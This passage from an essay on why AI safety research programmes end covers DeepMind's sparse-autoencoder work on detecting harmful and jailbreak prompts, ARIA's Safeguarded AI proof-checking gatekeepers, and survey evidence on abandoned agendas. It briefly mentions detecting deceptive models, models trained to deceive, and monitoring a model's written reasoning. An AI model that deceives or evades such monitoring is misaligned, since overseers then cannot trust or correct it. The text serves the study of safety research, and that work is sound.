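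Eleven months later, in March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues announced that the team was giving this research lower priority. Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model, so they couldn't check the dictionary directly. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with something as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already help with some practical task. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests from users, including those disguised with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards.

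The simple alternative was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal state by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team compared this with detectors that could use only one or a few dictionary entries. It thought these might do better on unfamiliar prompts because they had less room to learn accidental patterns.

The training set had about 4,000 prompts and four kinds of jailbreak. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. The tests also included harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capital letters.

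The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe given the autoencoder's reconstruction of the internal state also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder was probably losing information that the task needed.

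The autoencoders did help the team clean up its data. Their entries showed that the harmful and harmless examples differed in formatting, for instance in whether they ended in brackets. The cleanup may have helped the linear probe too, by removing a false clue it could have learned. But the team thought it could probably have found the problem by simpler means.

### Was it the method or the test?

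The team considered several explanations. Harmful intent might not be a basic concept inside the model, in which case the autoencoder was working as intended and the probe was combining many other concepts. Or the model might have the concept, but the autoencoder had failed to learn it. Smith and colleagues wrote that it is extremely hard to tell fundamental flaws from fixable ones, a difficulty MIRI's leaders also had in 2020.

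Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, thought the experiment gave little evidence about sparse autoencoders in particular, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce detectors that cope better with unfamiliar prompts. He thought the team had instead tested the idea that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. If that idea is wrong, the result counts against interpretability in general. He also thought researchers had chosen practical tasks badly, rarely picking ones where interpretability had a realistic chance of being useful. Ziegler made a similar complaint about execution when he criticised Redwood's choice of injuries.

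Another reader pointed out that the comparison favoured the linear probe. An autoencoder never reproduces the internal state perfectly, so a detector built on it has less information than a linear probe, which is already close to the ideal tool for finding a concept that people have defined and labelled. The reader suggested testing whether the dictionary could predict what the model would do next, such as whether it would refuse a request it had only partly read. This seems a better test of whether the dictionary captures the model's own concepts.

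Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the decision was never based on this experiment alone. He said that several other attempts to use autoencoders on practical tasks had failed, the dictionaries had many flaws, and the few successes felt niche. He would have accepted a result slightly worse than the probe's, but thought a large gap meant the autoencoder had missed the right concepts.

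*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match autoencoders at spotting false clues and poor-quality data. Rajamanoharan and Nanda are two of its five authors, so its evidence is not fully independent of their other work. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, interpretability researchers reported that their results had become "substantially more negative" since a post a few months earlier, a correction much like Redwood's.

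The explanation that fits best is that the idea was wrong, but this applies only to the ambitious hope that a bit more work on autoencoders would make models easy to interpret. The team kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring strange behaviour and said it was "not committing to giving up" on them. The test it set was reasonable for people who think they have little time, but it was strict, since neural networks themselves did worse than simpler methods on many tasks for years before overtaking them.

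The team next planned to study models deliberately trained to deceive, models that reason at length before answering, and how further training changes a model. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists Nanda among the researchers who apply light interpretability tools to specific safety problems rather than trying to work out everything a network does.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

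ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, published the plan for its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in early 2024. An AI system would propose, for example, how to balance an electricity grid, and supply a mathematical proof that its proposal met a safety specification. A "gatekeeper" would let through only proposals with valid proofs. According to Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA also hoped that a successful demonstration would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

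The programme had three parts. One group of researchers would build tools for writing mathematical models and checking proofs, another would develop the machine learning needed to use those tools, and a third would apply the system to areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

ARIA cancelled the machine learning part within eight months of opening it to applicants. ARIA's first call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), is dated 2 April. According to ARIA's funding page, this phase paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA (2025) then invited bids, due by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant to run the whole machine learning agenda.

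Close to that deadline, programme director David Dalrymple told two colleagues that he would more likely than not choose nobody. He recalled in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that he hadn't thought of cancelling the competition so late until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" He quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call.

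Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial models would soon do much of the work the £18 million was meant to fund. ARIA moved the money to the tools, which it plans to release as open source so that AI companies can use them to train their models to write proofs.

In 2026 ARIA also changed the applications part of the programme. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems and would concentrate on cybersecurity, though existing projects could finish. ARIA wrote that AI progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". In the revised thesis, Nora Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, added that international agreement on gatekeepers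 had become less likely to come in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with provably secure software. It ends in late 2027.

The cancelled machine learning work does not fit easily into the five causes. The main grant never started, so nobody had shown that the idea was wrong or the problem too hard. The closest cause is slow progress, since ARIA thought it had less time than before. But stopping a programme for slow progress leaves the work undone, whereas Dalrymple expected other people to do this work. Being overtaken is a separate reason to stop, and anyone thinking of reviving the research would need to check whether those people did the work.

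ARIA wanted to develop the technology and to give the £18 million to a nonprofit with strong governance and security that would look after it. Commercial models may provide the technology, but they don't provide such a nonprofit.

The gatekeeper plan is closer to a wrong idea, although the mistake was about politics and the AI industry. ARIA's original plan depended partly on governments agreeing to a common approach and on developers holding back dangerous models. The plan had to change even if its mathematics was right.

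ARIA could act quickly because the people who set the programme's direction also controlled its budget, which was not true of the Superalignment team. But the interview gives only ARIA's side, and the teams that had spent months on proposals might describe the decision differently.

ARIA gave up on making gatekeepers the standard way to use powerful AI. The programme kept its name and its £59 million budget, so checking only whether it still existed would not reveal the change.

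### What the yearly reviews record

The best public record of which lines of work are active is a yearly survey, the Shallow review. The 2023 edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, begins with Gavin's remark that the active agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. This was one person's impression, and some of the change may be old ideas under new names. If he was even half right, though, far more research has ended than the few published explanations suggest.

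The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists agendas with no public output that year and, separately, a "graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. It gives no totals. The first list includes Anthropic's work on overseeing a model through the reasoning it writes down, and xAI's Tensor Programs. The graveyard includes the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, MIRI's agent foundations work, David Krueger's lab at Cambridge, one group's work on how language models interact, OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, and "the name" of OpenAI's Superalignment team.

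Research often continues after a programme is placed in the review's graveyard. Krueger's lab is listed there but also appears among the review's active groups, at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. When one reader asked whether OpenAI had closed the whole Superalignment team rather than just dropped the name, a reviewer replied that the team was gone but others in the field were still pursuing its agenda, and the reader agreed.

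Work on an idea can continue after a programme goes quiet. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 17 outputs on monitoring a model's written reasoning, which is much the same idea as the Anthropic agenda that had gone quiet a year earlier. The review also still lists weak-to-strong generalization and estimates that between 2 and 20 full-time researchers work on it.

A long list of outputs also doesn't mean that a method is working. The 2025 edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists 44 outputs for research on sparse autoencoders and similar methods, the second-longest list of any agenda, in the same year that DeepMind's team stepped back from that research. Shallow Review also lists ARC's research as active under *Heuristic explanations*, with 1 to 10 full-time staff, and includes Matolcsi's critique of that research among the outputs.

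This evidence doesn't show how many agendas end without an announcement, and the reviews' method would make them hard to count. The 2025 reviewers covered about 70 agendas and spent about two hours on each. They used only public information and admitted that they mostly captured work that is already easy to write a paper about. The 2024 edition left out research without some kind of manifesto, so it would have missed an idea that a few people tried and dropped before describing it. The reviewers also split, merge and rename agendas each year, so an agenda can disappear from the list because the headings changed.

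Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to break reasoning into small steps, is hard to classify. Its work led to Elicit, a research assistant. The 2024 review treats Elicit as an active safety agenda because it could improve researchers' reasoning and encourage developers to supervise how an AI system reaches an answer as well as the answer. Elicit may have these benefits, but they don't show whether the original research succeeded.

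### Whose endings become public

The known endings became public for particular reasons. MIRI, Redwood and DeepMind's team published their own accounts. Matolcsi and Leike criticised organisations they had left, and OpenAI was famous enough to interest reporters. ARIA had advertised a large grant and could hardly cancel it without saying so publicly.

Most endings have none of these features. For example, a doctoral student graduates and takes a job in another field, a company moves two researchers to a product team, or a small nonprofit loses its grant. Nobody has a strong reason to write about these endings, and reporters don't ask about them.

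A made-up example shows how large this distortion could be. Suppose 100 research projects stop, 30 after a clear failure or public dispute and 70 because people drift away. If one in three of the first group and one in 35 of the second lead to a public account, outsiders will read ten accounts of failure or conflict and two of drift. They will conclude that about 83% of projects end in failure or conflict, when the true figure is 30%.

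The known cases also make the field look more candid than it probably is, because leaders who publish a retrospective are likely to be more open about failure than those who don't. Any comparison that relies on organisations' own statements, including the one with DeepMind and ARIA, has the same bias.

The bias probably affects some causes more than others. Researchers can write up a failed experiment, but they have very little to report when they lose a grant or lose interest. Small groups could therefore lose support much more often than the famous example of OpenAI suggests. The five causes are useful for describing what can happen, but the known cases can't be used to estimate how often each one occurs.

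Unpublished failures don't invalidate individual findings, such as the linear probe beating the autoencoders in DeepMind's test, but they do affect what people try next. Smith and colleagues suspected that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders. This would have been easier to notice earlier if more people had published disappointing results.

Arb Research already contacts people from most of the agendas it lists as silent or inactive, to check for work it has missed. If it also asked them why the work had stopped, even one-line answers would record reasons that nobody would write a whole post about.
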